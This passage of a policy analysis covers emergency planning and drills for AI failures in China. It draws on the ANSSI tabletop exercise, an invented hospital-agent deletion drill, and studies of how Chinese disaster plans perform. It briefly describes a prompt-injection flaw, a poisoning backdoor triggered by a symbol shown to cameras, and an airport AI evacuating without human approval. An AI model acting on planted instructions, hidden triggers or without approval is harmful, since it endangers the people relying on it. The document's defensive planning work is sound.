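| Filing | Detailed national rules for centrally owned groups only; sector and local rules for others | Filing with the lead department, perhaps at registration |
| Exercises | Training and drills under TC260's guide | Joint exercises with officials and major customers |

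## What would AI developers have to practise?

AI developers in China must rehearse their emergency plans, but no binding national rule appears to require them to rehearse for a failure of the AI itself. Article 30 of the 2024 Measures also requires training for the managers and specialist responders who would carry out the plans. Article 32 does not list AI developers among the organisations that must hold exercises suited to their hazards. The plan that the Cybersecurity Law requires of them covers only cybersecurity incidents, so a developer could meet all these duties by practising for a data leak.

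Hospitals, however, are on the Article 32 list. In the invented Hangzhou example, the thirty hospitals would therefore have to hold such exercises, but the company that supplies them would not.

TC260's emergency response guide comes closer to what the company needs because it recommends drills and simulations for AI services, although Digital Policy Alert's summary gives no frequency or pass mark. Werner's *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024) reports that one example in the December 2024 draft was an AI system that generated misleading medical information. That would be a more useful subject for a drill than another leak, because the cybersecurity plans don't clearly cover it. Microsoft gives more specific advice to companies that use AI, recommending at least one exercise a year with problems peculiar to AI, such as a new type of harm, an unclear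 cause or a flood of bad outputs.

Developers also have a practical reason to keep records of their exercises. During 2026, Chinese police inspected AI models and services that had registered with the authorities. On 6 December, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported that most operators still concentrated on preventing their models from producing the wrong content, and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data. The bureau warned that a rule has no value in an inspection if the company cannot prove it has carried it out, and may even become grounds for finding mismanagement. The warning was about security rules in general, but a shutdown procedure that nobody has ever tried would be an obvious example.

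### From a scenario to a plan

A national standard on building scenarios for emergency plans, GB/T 46791-2025, which the MEM proposed, took effect in China on 1 July 2026. It is a recommended standard for governments and their departments, and other organisations can use it as a reference. The drafters included the Central Party School and two provincial power companies, but no major AI developer.

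Under the standard, drafters start with a scenario, identify the tasks it creates, and then identify the capabilities those tasks require. They assess and revise the plan only after these steps. The Hangzhou company could use the same method.

The company would first review its risks and existing plans, then choose a scenario. The standard favours scenarios that are plausible or typical, do severe harm, need several parties to respond and involve as many tasks as possible. The deleted-records scenario fits these criteria well. The company could choose by looking at past events, risk trends and expert opinion, or by placing each candidate in a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. An event of medium likelihood and the highest severity is rated "major" (重大), the highest of four risk grades.

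The matrix is less suitable for AI catastrophes, because an event with the highest severity but the lowest likelihood gets only the third grade, the same as a very likely event with the lowest severity. An agent that escaped its operators' control could therefore get the same grade as a frequent, trivial fault. But the matrix is optional and severity is a separate selection criterion, so drafters who worry about loss of control can still choose that scenario.

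Next, the company would develop the scenario. It would describe the organisations involved, the setting and the local capacity to respond, and state its assumptions, including unfavourable ones about timing. It would then follow the event from its hidden beginnings to its decline and mark the points where it could get much worse, such as when the agent reaches the backups, or when doctors on the morning ward round start prescribing without allergy records. The company would estimate injuries, financial losses, interrupted services, public alarm and knock-on events. If it had no useful statistics, it could ask experts to reason from similar cases in China and abroad.

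The company would then list the tasks in each phase, from preparation to recovery. One task would be to warn the hospitals before suspending the agent. The standard has a form for each task that covers who is responsible, who helps, the procedure, the resources needed and available, and what happens if nobody does the task. While filling in the form, the company might discover that it needs twenty people to make phone calls at two in the morning but has only three available.

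An AI developer would compare its needs with its present capabilities under six headings: organisation, working mechanisms, staff, equipment, plans, and training and exercises. For each shortfall, it would write down a remedy, the department responsible and a deadline.

Finally, the company would check the plan against the scenario. The standard has six checks:

- whether the plans cover every task
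- whether they fit together
- whether they name everyone responsible
- whether the procedures are fast enough
- whether there is an alternative if, say, the telephone network fails
- whether responders can call on extra resources

The most demanding check is whether related plans fit together. They should agree on tasks, reporting routes, shared resources and how one commander hands over to another. If the company planned to give hospitals ten minutes' warning and the hospitals had planned for an hour, the check should reveal the conflict.

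Once a plan is in force, the standard calls for regular exercises based on the scenario, followed by revisions where necessary. It does not specify how often the exercises should be held.

### Exercises that have taken place

No Chinese agency or developer appears to have published an account of an exercise about an AI failure. The best-documented recent example took place in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit, when France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, brought together more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from some 70 companies. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes a tabletop exercise in which AI and cybersecurity specialists worked together in crisis teams. Two facilitators ran each team, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security.

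The players had a little over two hours to work through six fictional days. In the script, ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, an open-source office assistant called Alfred has a flaw that lets attackers steal data by feeding it malicious instructions. A trading company that uses Alfred learns from social media that it may be a victim. Blackmail emails follow, and then the attackers publish confidential documents.

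On the sixth day, the video surveillance AI at an airport produces many false alarms and orders an evacuation without human approval. The supplier of both systems then traces the fault to poisoned training data. An attacker had trained the airport's model to react to a particular symbol and hired people to hold it up to the cameras.

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants recommended cutting a compromised system off from the internet but leaving its power on, to preserve evidence. They doubted that ordinary software patches would work well for AI models, because an update may disrupt the changes customers have made to their own versions. Instead, a developer might strengthen the filters around the model, replace the model temporarily or adjust selected parameters.

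Participants were less consistent about whether AI needs a new kind of crisis management. One passage of the summary calls for a fundamentally new approach, but the same discussion ends with the view that organisations only need to build AI into their existing arrangements. ANSSI's main report takes the second view and recommends including AI teams in crisis plans, preparing manual replacements for AI in critical processes, and limiting what AI systems can decide by themselves.

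The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people find difficult but weak evidence of how well they would perform, because the teams discussed open questions and nobody had to restore a system under time pressure. Both scenarios were also attacks, so the players did not have to deal with a model that had gone wrong without being attacked.

The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises. The first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and included officials from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. It helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an AI incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second, in which AI companies and operators of critical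 infrastructure tested a draft of the agency's guide to working together on AI security incidents. The CAC could test a draft AI plan in the same way, since a command structure is much easier to change before the plan is approved.

### An exercise for the hospital case

The exercise below is an illustration, not one prescribed by any regulator. Its times and pass marks are invented, except for the reporting deadlines. The company would run it at night with several hospitals, using a separate test system and made-up patient records. The first two hours would run in real time. The organisers would then move the clock forward, but engineers would still have to restore the test records.

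| Time since first alert | What the players learn | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The agent is deleting records unusually fast at one hospital | Check the alert and start a log of decisions |
| 10 minutes | Two more hospitals show the same pattern since the evening's update | Withdraw the agent's permission to delete records everywhere |
| 20 minutes | The manager who can suspend the service does not answer the telephone | Find the deputy and decide whether to suspend it |
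| 30 minutes | One hospital cannot see patients' allergies; another needs the agent to order drugs | Telephone every customer and tell them to print medication lists |
| 45 minutes | Thirty hospitals have lost records | Grade the incident and start reporting to the authorities |
| 1 hour | Deletions continue at four hospitals through a second account | Suspend the agent there immediately, and elsewhere once staff are ready |
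| 6 hours | Engineers find a clean backup that is twelve hours old | Choose which hospitals to restore first |
| 24 hours | The old records are back, but staff have been writing on paper since | Add the paper notes and have each hospital check the result |
| 3 days | The company wants to restart the agent | Agree on who approves this, and begin without permission to change records |

The engineer on call should not need anyone's approval to withdraw the permission to delete, because the hospitals lose little if the alert proves false. A full suspension is riskier, so it should need approval from a manager or a deputy with the same written authority. Microsoft likewise recommends fixing an AI incident in stages, so that responders can reduce the harm within the first hour.

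Before anyone restarts a machine, engineers should save the version of the model, the update, the instructions the agent received, its permissions and a record of everything it did. ANSSI also suggests keeping a structured record of the model's reasoning, which could help investigators but may not fully explain what the model did.

The company needs to tell the hospitals first, because their patients are in danger. It then has to report to the local industry regulator and the provincial cyberspace office by the official deadlines, and some of the hospitals may have to report as well. The company should send what it knows and state plainly that it has not found the cause.

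The company should first restore the records for intensive care and urgent surgery. Its largest customer may expect priority, so managers should settle the order with doctors before the exercise.

| What the organisers test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Stopping the damage | The agent can no longer delete records at any hospital 30 minutes after the first alert, apart from the account planted by the organisers |
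| Authority | Someone with written authority decides on suspension within 40 minutes, although the first manager is unreachable |
| Warning customers | A named person at 95% of hospitals confirms the warning within an hour |
| Safe suspension | No hospital loses the agent without warning, unless the agent is still deleting its records |
| Reporting | Every report meets its deadline, and the reports agree on the facts |
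| Evidence | An outside engineer can reconstruct every deletion at a hospital chosen at random |
| Recovery | Engineers restore one hospital's test records within eight hours of finding the backup, with no allergy or current drug missing in a sample of 200 patients |

These results should not be averaged, because a company should fail if it sent perfect reports but could not stop the agent, or if it restored the records without the allergies. A company that failed could have three months to correct its plan, as metro operators do, before repeating the parts it failed.

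### What an ordinary cyber exercise would miss

A company that already rehearses for cyberattacks would find many of these steps familiar. In a typical cyber exercise, however, the players assume there is an intruder and try to remove them. The Hangzhou company would not know at first whether it was dealing with a bad update, a misunderstood instruction or an attacker who had hidden commands in a file. ANSSI's participants also thought that attacks were often harder to distinguish from malfunctions with AI, and wanted teams from several disciplines to investigate.

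The organisers could run the exercise twice, with the same opening but a different cause. Returning to the previous version would solve the problem if the update was at fault, but it might do nothing if someone had poisoned the training data long before, as in the airport scenario. Players who had memorised the first answer would learn in the second run that it doesn't always work.

Copies outside the company's control need their own part of the exercise. Suppose the agent uses an openly released (open-weight) model, and twelve hospitals run it on their own servers. The company can only find the people running those copies, explain the danger and give them a safer version. The organisers should count how many of the twelve hospitals the company can identify, how many it reaches and how many install the safer version. They could also ask a cloud provider and a model-sharing site to take part.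 ANSSI adds that public warnings should make sense to data scientists, who may be running the model without a security background.

The other big difference is that shutting down the service can injure people. Cybersecurity staff learn to isolate a compromised system quickly, which is usually right when the alternative is losing more data. But hospitals that use the agent to handle drug orders and beds may be safer with a partly working agent for another half hour. ANSSI's participants discussed a "controlled downgrade" of critical AI systems that would keep essential operations running. The company could do this by letting the agent show records and pass on drug orders while blocking every deletion.

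The company cannot judge on its own whether a hospital is ready to work without the agent. Nurses and pharmacists need to take part in the exercise and work from paper for at least an hour, so that the organisers can see how many prescriptions they get wrong. This makes the exercise more expensive, and hospitals may resist it. But hospitals already have to hold exercises under Article 32, so they could combine the two.

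### Comparing plans before an emergency

Even a company that passed this exercise might not know what the authorities or its cloud provider would do in a real emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers, infrastructure operators and governments should share their planned responses with each other beforehand. Each would explain what would trigger action, what it would do and how it would decide.

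Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, observes that frontier safety policies concentrate on prevention. Even prevention that is about 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure. But companies have little reason to pay for a coordinated response, because the benefits are spread across society and the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps staff in reserve. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate still stopped investing enough when they were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay. The suggested reason is that people expect joint action to fail when they can't predict what others will do.

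The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, which an independent panel with rotating members would choose. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for these scenarios, including the resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in the plans, suggest improvements, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The library could be widely accessible while the plans stayed restricted.

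In the hospital case, the Hangzhou company might file a plan to suspend its agent ten minutes after confirming deletions at two hospitals. A hospital in Anhui might file a plan that requires forty minutes to print medication lists. Zhejiang's cyberspace office might expect any suspension that affects other provinces to need its approval. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but anyone who read all three would see that they conflict.

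China's rules on consultation and disclosure already go some way towards having organisations compare their emergency plans, but no office is responsible for comparing private AI companies' plans with those of hospitals and cloud providers. A lead department for AI could do this, starting with a few scenarios and volunteers. Mengesha's minimum version adds little more than regular tabletop exercises and a body to review the plans.

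The proposal is untested in practice, and Mengesha acknowledges several ways it could fail. Companies might file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Officials might take a full registry as proof that everyone is ready. Companies or agencies could also influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. To make the plans more credible, Mengesha suggests rewarding good ones with access to public computing resources or government contracts, and requiring companies to post a bond that they lose if they fail to act.

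Some companies would still prefer not to commit in advance, especially when a false alarm could drive away customers. In China, the police bureau's warning about rules that exist only on paper might deter empty promises, but it could also lead companies to promise very little. A regulator could reduce this problem by treating failures in an exercise as problems to fix, and penalising only companies that fake the results or refuse to fix what they find.

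## Do Chinese emergency plans work when they are needed?

Most research on Chinese emergency plans examines the documents or people's opinions of them. Much less examines what difference a plan made once an emergency had begun, so the best evidence of how well the plans work comes from investigations of disasters.

Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used its flood plan in July 2021. On 20 July, after days of rain, the city's flood headquarters raised its response from Level IV, the lowest, to Level II at 11:00 and to Level I, the highest, at 16:30. In the Level I notice, the headquarters cited the plan but also described serious flooding already under way in the city, according to Zhengzhou Daily's front page of 21 July 2021. The disaster left 380 people dead or missing in Zhengzhou, out of 398 in the province, investigators said in Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问*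 (2022).

The metro's response was worse. *What makes a specialised emergency plan effective?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took two hours to decide to halt the flooded Line 5, and that nobody activated an emergency response at any point. China's State Council approved an investigation report that faulted the city's leaders for a weak sense of risk. The report found that many of the deaths were preventable, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*. A better-written plan might have helped, but the larger failure was that people acted late on the plans they had.

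### Copied plans and vague duties

The most detailed study of how people use plans comes from Jiangsu, a rich coastal province. *Policy implementation challenges and the ritualization of public health emergency plans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) draws on 1,485 questionnaires from 13 cities, interviews with 30 community emergency staff and 30 residents, and the text of 85 plans. It uses "ritualization" to mean that officials write a plan, rehearse it and announce that they are activating it, then ignore it or follow only parts of it.

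| Questionnaire item about the community | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| The emergency plan is feasible | 32.7% |
| The plan divides responsibility clearly | 39.8% |
| Different plans have strong links | 42.4% |
| The plan is consistent with higher-level plans | 43.2% |
| Officials update the plan regularly | 59.7% |
| Leaders prefer to command on the spot instead of following the plan | 73.9% |

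These are opinions, and some respondents may never have read the plan they were judging. One resident told interviewers she hadn't known a public health plan existed before COVID-19. The comparison of the documents is firmer evidence. Of 65 community plans, 27 were highly similar and repeated the same general measures regardless of the community's geography, population or supplies. One plan specified that the community "should carry out the early rescue", but not who should do it or how.

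A community leader said that plans were for inspections by superiors, and that you did not need to follow one if you dealt with the emergency effectively. The Jiangsu study treats this attitude as part of the problem, but it is also a fairly sensible response to a plan copied from another neighbourhood.

*Research progress and application of emergency plans in China* (Xiong, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a review of two decades of research, found that most lower-level departments copied higher-level plans and that most grassroots earthquake plans were a page long. Reports on recent major accidents often attributed the start of the response to leaders' instructions rather than to the plan.

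In *Evidence-based evaluation and optimization paths of public health emergency response plans*, Fan and Wang (2025) compared 31 provincial health emergency plans with the national one. On average, the provincial plans repeated 82.3% of the national plan's main headings and core contents. A lower plan has to agree with the one above it, so the overlap isn't a fault in itself. The gaps in local content matter more. Only five provinces had added clauses for their own risks, such as Yunnan's on cases arriving across the Myanmar border, and only 12 had a clear list of each department's duties. They report that during COVID-19, seven provinces were slow to distribute supplies because the industry and civil affairs departments had no clear division of work.

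They also tried to measure what better plans achieve. In their regressions, each extra source of monitoring outside the health system, such as pharmacies tracking sales of fever medicine, was associated with a top-level COVID-19 response that started 2.34 hours sooner. It is hard to accept this as cause and effect, because there are only 31 cases and the model leaves out differences in medical resources. A bigger problem is that many provinces probably wrote the text of their plans after the response it is supposed to explain, since 19 of the plans date from 2020 or later and most revisions in that period were reactions to the epidemic.

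### Good marks for weak plans

Several Chinese studies score plans by checking whether the text contains each item on a long list. Li and colleagues did this for metro emergency plans in 33 cities, using 42 items in nine groups. Metro plans are special plans, the type that would probably suit AI best. The plans averaged 7.83 out of nine, and even the lowest score, 7.00 for Wuxi's 2014 plan, counted as good.

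Yet 27 of the 33 plans had no risk assessment section. Eight plans from 2014 to 2019 had never been revised, and all eight scored well. The researchers also noticed that cities often copied structure and content from each other's plans, which they call "transplantation", and wrote too little about the dangers specific to their own tunnels. They acknowledge that their scores may not reflect how a plan works in practice. Zhengzhou's plan was not in the sample, so the study can't show whether a metro plan that failed in a real flood would have scored badly beforehand.

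*总体应急预案的府际差异与量化评价* (2023) made a similar comparison of 29 provincial overall plans and also rated them good on the whole, but weaker on command and on how officials manage the plans themselves. Plans that provinces issued or revised after the pandemic scored better than older ones, though they had less on emergency resources.

Researchers in the nuclear industry are more sceptical about scoring. Meng, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *核应急救援队伍应急预案量化评估研究* that no country, including China, has a scientific and workable way to evaluate nuclear emergency plans, and they propose their own system of indicators. Nuclear plans are among China's oldest, so if even they lack a reliable scoring method, drafters of an AI plan shouldn't expect to find one ready.

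### What companies file

The evidence most relevant to AI developers comes from factories. In November 2022, Hunan province's environment department checked 83 plans for pollution emergencies, 69 of them from industrial companies. Local environment offices had already accepted all 83 for filing.

The Hunan Department of Ecology and Environment spot-checked emergency plans for environmental incidents and rated 33 good or fairly good, 37 average and 13 fairly poor or poor (*关于全省突发环境事件应急预案抽查评查情况的通报*, 2022). One cement company's plan analysed the risk of a liquid ammonia leak, although the company had no liquid ammonia on site. A company that processed antimony, a toxic metal, had no chemicals in stock for treating antimony pollution. Some companies copied their risk analysis from old environmental impact reports, and some plans appeared to understate the risk on purpose. Five companies had held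 no exercises or training.

Consultants wrote 43 of the plans. Their work was uneven, but companies that wrote their own plans generally did worse. Local offices were also at fault for filing seven plans without the required record of an expert visit to the site.

A useless company plan can put emergency responders' lives at risk. In August 2015, explosions at the Ruihai company's chemical warehouse in Tianjin killed 165 people, about two thirds of them firefighters and police. Xiong and colleagues describe Ruihai's plan as a formality, written without any risk assessment. They also argue that the water and foam used by firefighters, who didn't know exactly what was burning, indirectly contributed to the second, larger explosion.

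### Do exercises help?

*应急预案演练对公共卫生管理人员应对突发事件能力的影响* (Wang Gang, 2024) compared two groups of managers who handled public health events at a hospital in Jining, Shandong province. The 35 managers in the control group worked under ordinary management during 2021. The other 33 took part in emergency exercises between April 2022 and April 2023. Both groups improved, but the group that did the exercises scored significantly higher on every measure, including preparation, information management and handling events on the spot.

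The exercises may well have helped. But the two groups worked in different years, and the second had more experience of the pandemic, which could have raised its scores even without the exercises. The study also covers only one hospital, and a statistically significant difference can be small.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would leave the main question open. It could show whether managers know the reporting route and can describe the right steps, but not whether they would wake a superior at three in the morning or admit that they had lost control of the situation. Surprise exercises would give better evidence, as would comparing response times in real incidents at hospitals that had practised and those that had not.

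People have complained that exercises are scripted, and both the emergency and transport ministries have acknowledged the problem, but neither has said how common it is. In the Jiangsu survey, about half the respondents had joined a community exercise, but only 35.5% thought that leaders checked plans and exercises carefully. One resident said people were more enthusiastic when the organisers handed out gifts.

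### Two arguments from 2024

In *突发事件应急预案的若干理论与实践问题思辨* (2024), Jiang Chuansheng, Zhang Jian and colleagues argue that a plan's value depends on the whole process of making and maintaining it, from the risk assessment and the drafting group to exercises and revisions. They want officials to build the plan system by focusing on this process rather than judging plans by outcomes. They also discuss how to balance planning with adapting, since responders need a plan they can follow but also change.

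It makes sense to judge plans by process because outcomes also depend on luck and the size of the disaster, so a place can do well with a poor plan or badly with a good one. But officials can complete every step without producing a usable plan. The Jiangsu communities wrote plans and held exercises, and many of them still had plans that people thought unusable. An office that judged itself only by the steps it had completed would miss this problem.

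You Zhibin, who works at the Central Party School's emergency management training centre, sees command as the weak point. *中国应急预案体系的建设方向探讨* (You, 2024) cites the Zhengzhou flood and COVID-19 as evidence that plans need to set out command properly. It proposes making unified command a guiding principle of the whole plan system, developing plans and command bodies together, and changing the law to support them. The low marks for command in the 29 provincial plans are consistent with this view.

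You's article came out in February 2024, and the revision of the Emergency Response Law later that year met part of the demand by strengthening both plans and command bodies. But unified command also makes everyone depend on the judgement of one person or body. Zhengzhou's leaders underestimated the risk, and giving them more authority would not have corrected that. A plan would also have to specify when the commander must act, and let people lower down take urgent steps without waiting.

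### Did the 2024 Measures fix the problem?

These complaints are at least a decade old. *Critical Problems in Improving Emergency Plans in China* (2014) noted that critics often found plans insufficiently relevant, practical and workable. The 2013 and 2024 Measures both open with the aim of improving plans in these three respects.

The newer text does more to achieve these aims through its rules on preparing to draft plans, checking the links between them and evaluating exercises. The ministry official who explained the Measures also called on departments to check how well local authorities carry them out. Beijing has drafted a standard for evaluating a whole system of emergency plans.

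Studies published since then provide little evidence on whether any of this has worked. The metro plans in the 2025 study all date from July 2023 or earlier, and Fan and Wang don't separate provinces that have revised their plans under the new rules from those that haven't. In *药品安全突发事件应急预案管理创新与发展*, Chen Hui and Luo Jie (2024) only predict that the Measures will improve planning for drug-safety emergencies. Many local governments are still revising their plans in the current round, so a fair test may not be possible for a few years.

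### The case for imperfect plans

A plan can still be useful when events depart from it. Li and colleagues argue that no plan can cover every situation, and that one that tries to will get in responders' way. Drafting a plan can also be useful in itself, because officials from different departments have to agree on who does what, and they learn whom to call.

The Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 fits this defence quite well. According to Xiong and colleagues, the China Earthquake Administration began its top-level response 13 minutes after the earthquake, and the army activated its plan five minutes later. Yet Sichuan's plans were written for a much smaller disaster. There were too few supplies, and the first batch took 40 hours to reach a railway station in Chengdu, the provincial capital. The division of roles worked even though the plans' assumptions were wrong. But the army would presumably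 have moved quickly without a plan, so it is hard to say how much of the speed was due to planning.

This defence also holds only if the people who would carry out the plan wrote it. If a factory hires a consultant to write its plan, its night-shift workers don't meet anyone from the fire brigade in the process.

### What carries over to AI

The findings about how officials and companies behave probably apply to AI plans too, because many of the same offices would write, file and rehearse them. Cities would be tempted to copy a national AI plan. Copying the chapter on who commands would do little harm, but a copied list of hospitals that depend on AI agents would be useless. Some developers would hire consultants, and a local office that can't spot a missing site-visit form is unlikely to notice that a shutdown procedure doesn't work. The lesson from Tianjin also applies, because engineers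 sent to stop an agent need to know beforehand which systems it can reach and what will fail when they cut it off.

Other findings depend on hazards that recur. After a flood, officials can see which pump failed and rewrite the plan, and most of the provincial health plans revised since 2020 changed because of a real epidemic. An AI plan might go for years without being corrected this way. The Jiangsu leader who preferred to improvise may have been right about a burst pipe or a familiar illness, but few officials have handled an AI emergency, so they would have less experience to draw on and would need the plan more. Its drafters, however, would also lack experience.

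In their paper on frontier safety policies, Zhang and colleagues describe catastrophic AI risks as unprecedented but still see China's emergency system as a foundation, with much of the technical work left to do. The record of ordinary disasters supports both points, but it also suggests that familiarity with a hazard offers less protection than it seems to. Zhengzhou was familiar with floods, but on 20 July 2021 one of its weather stations recorded 624 millimetres of rain, nearly the city's annual average of 641.
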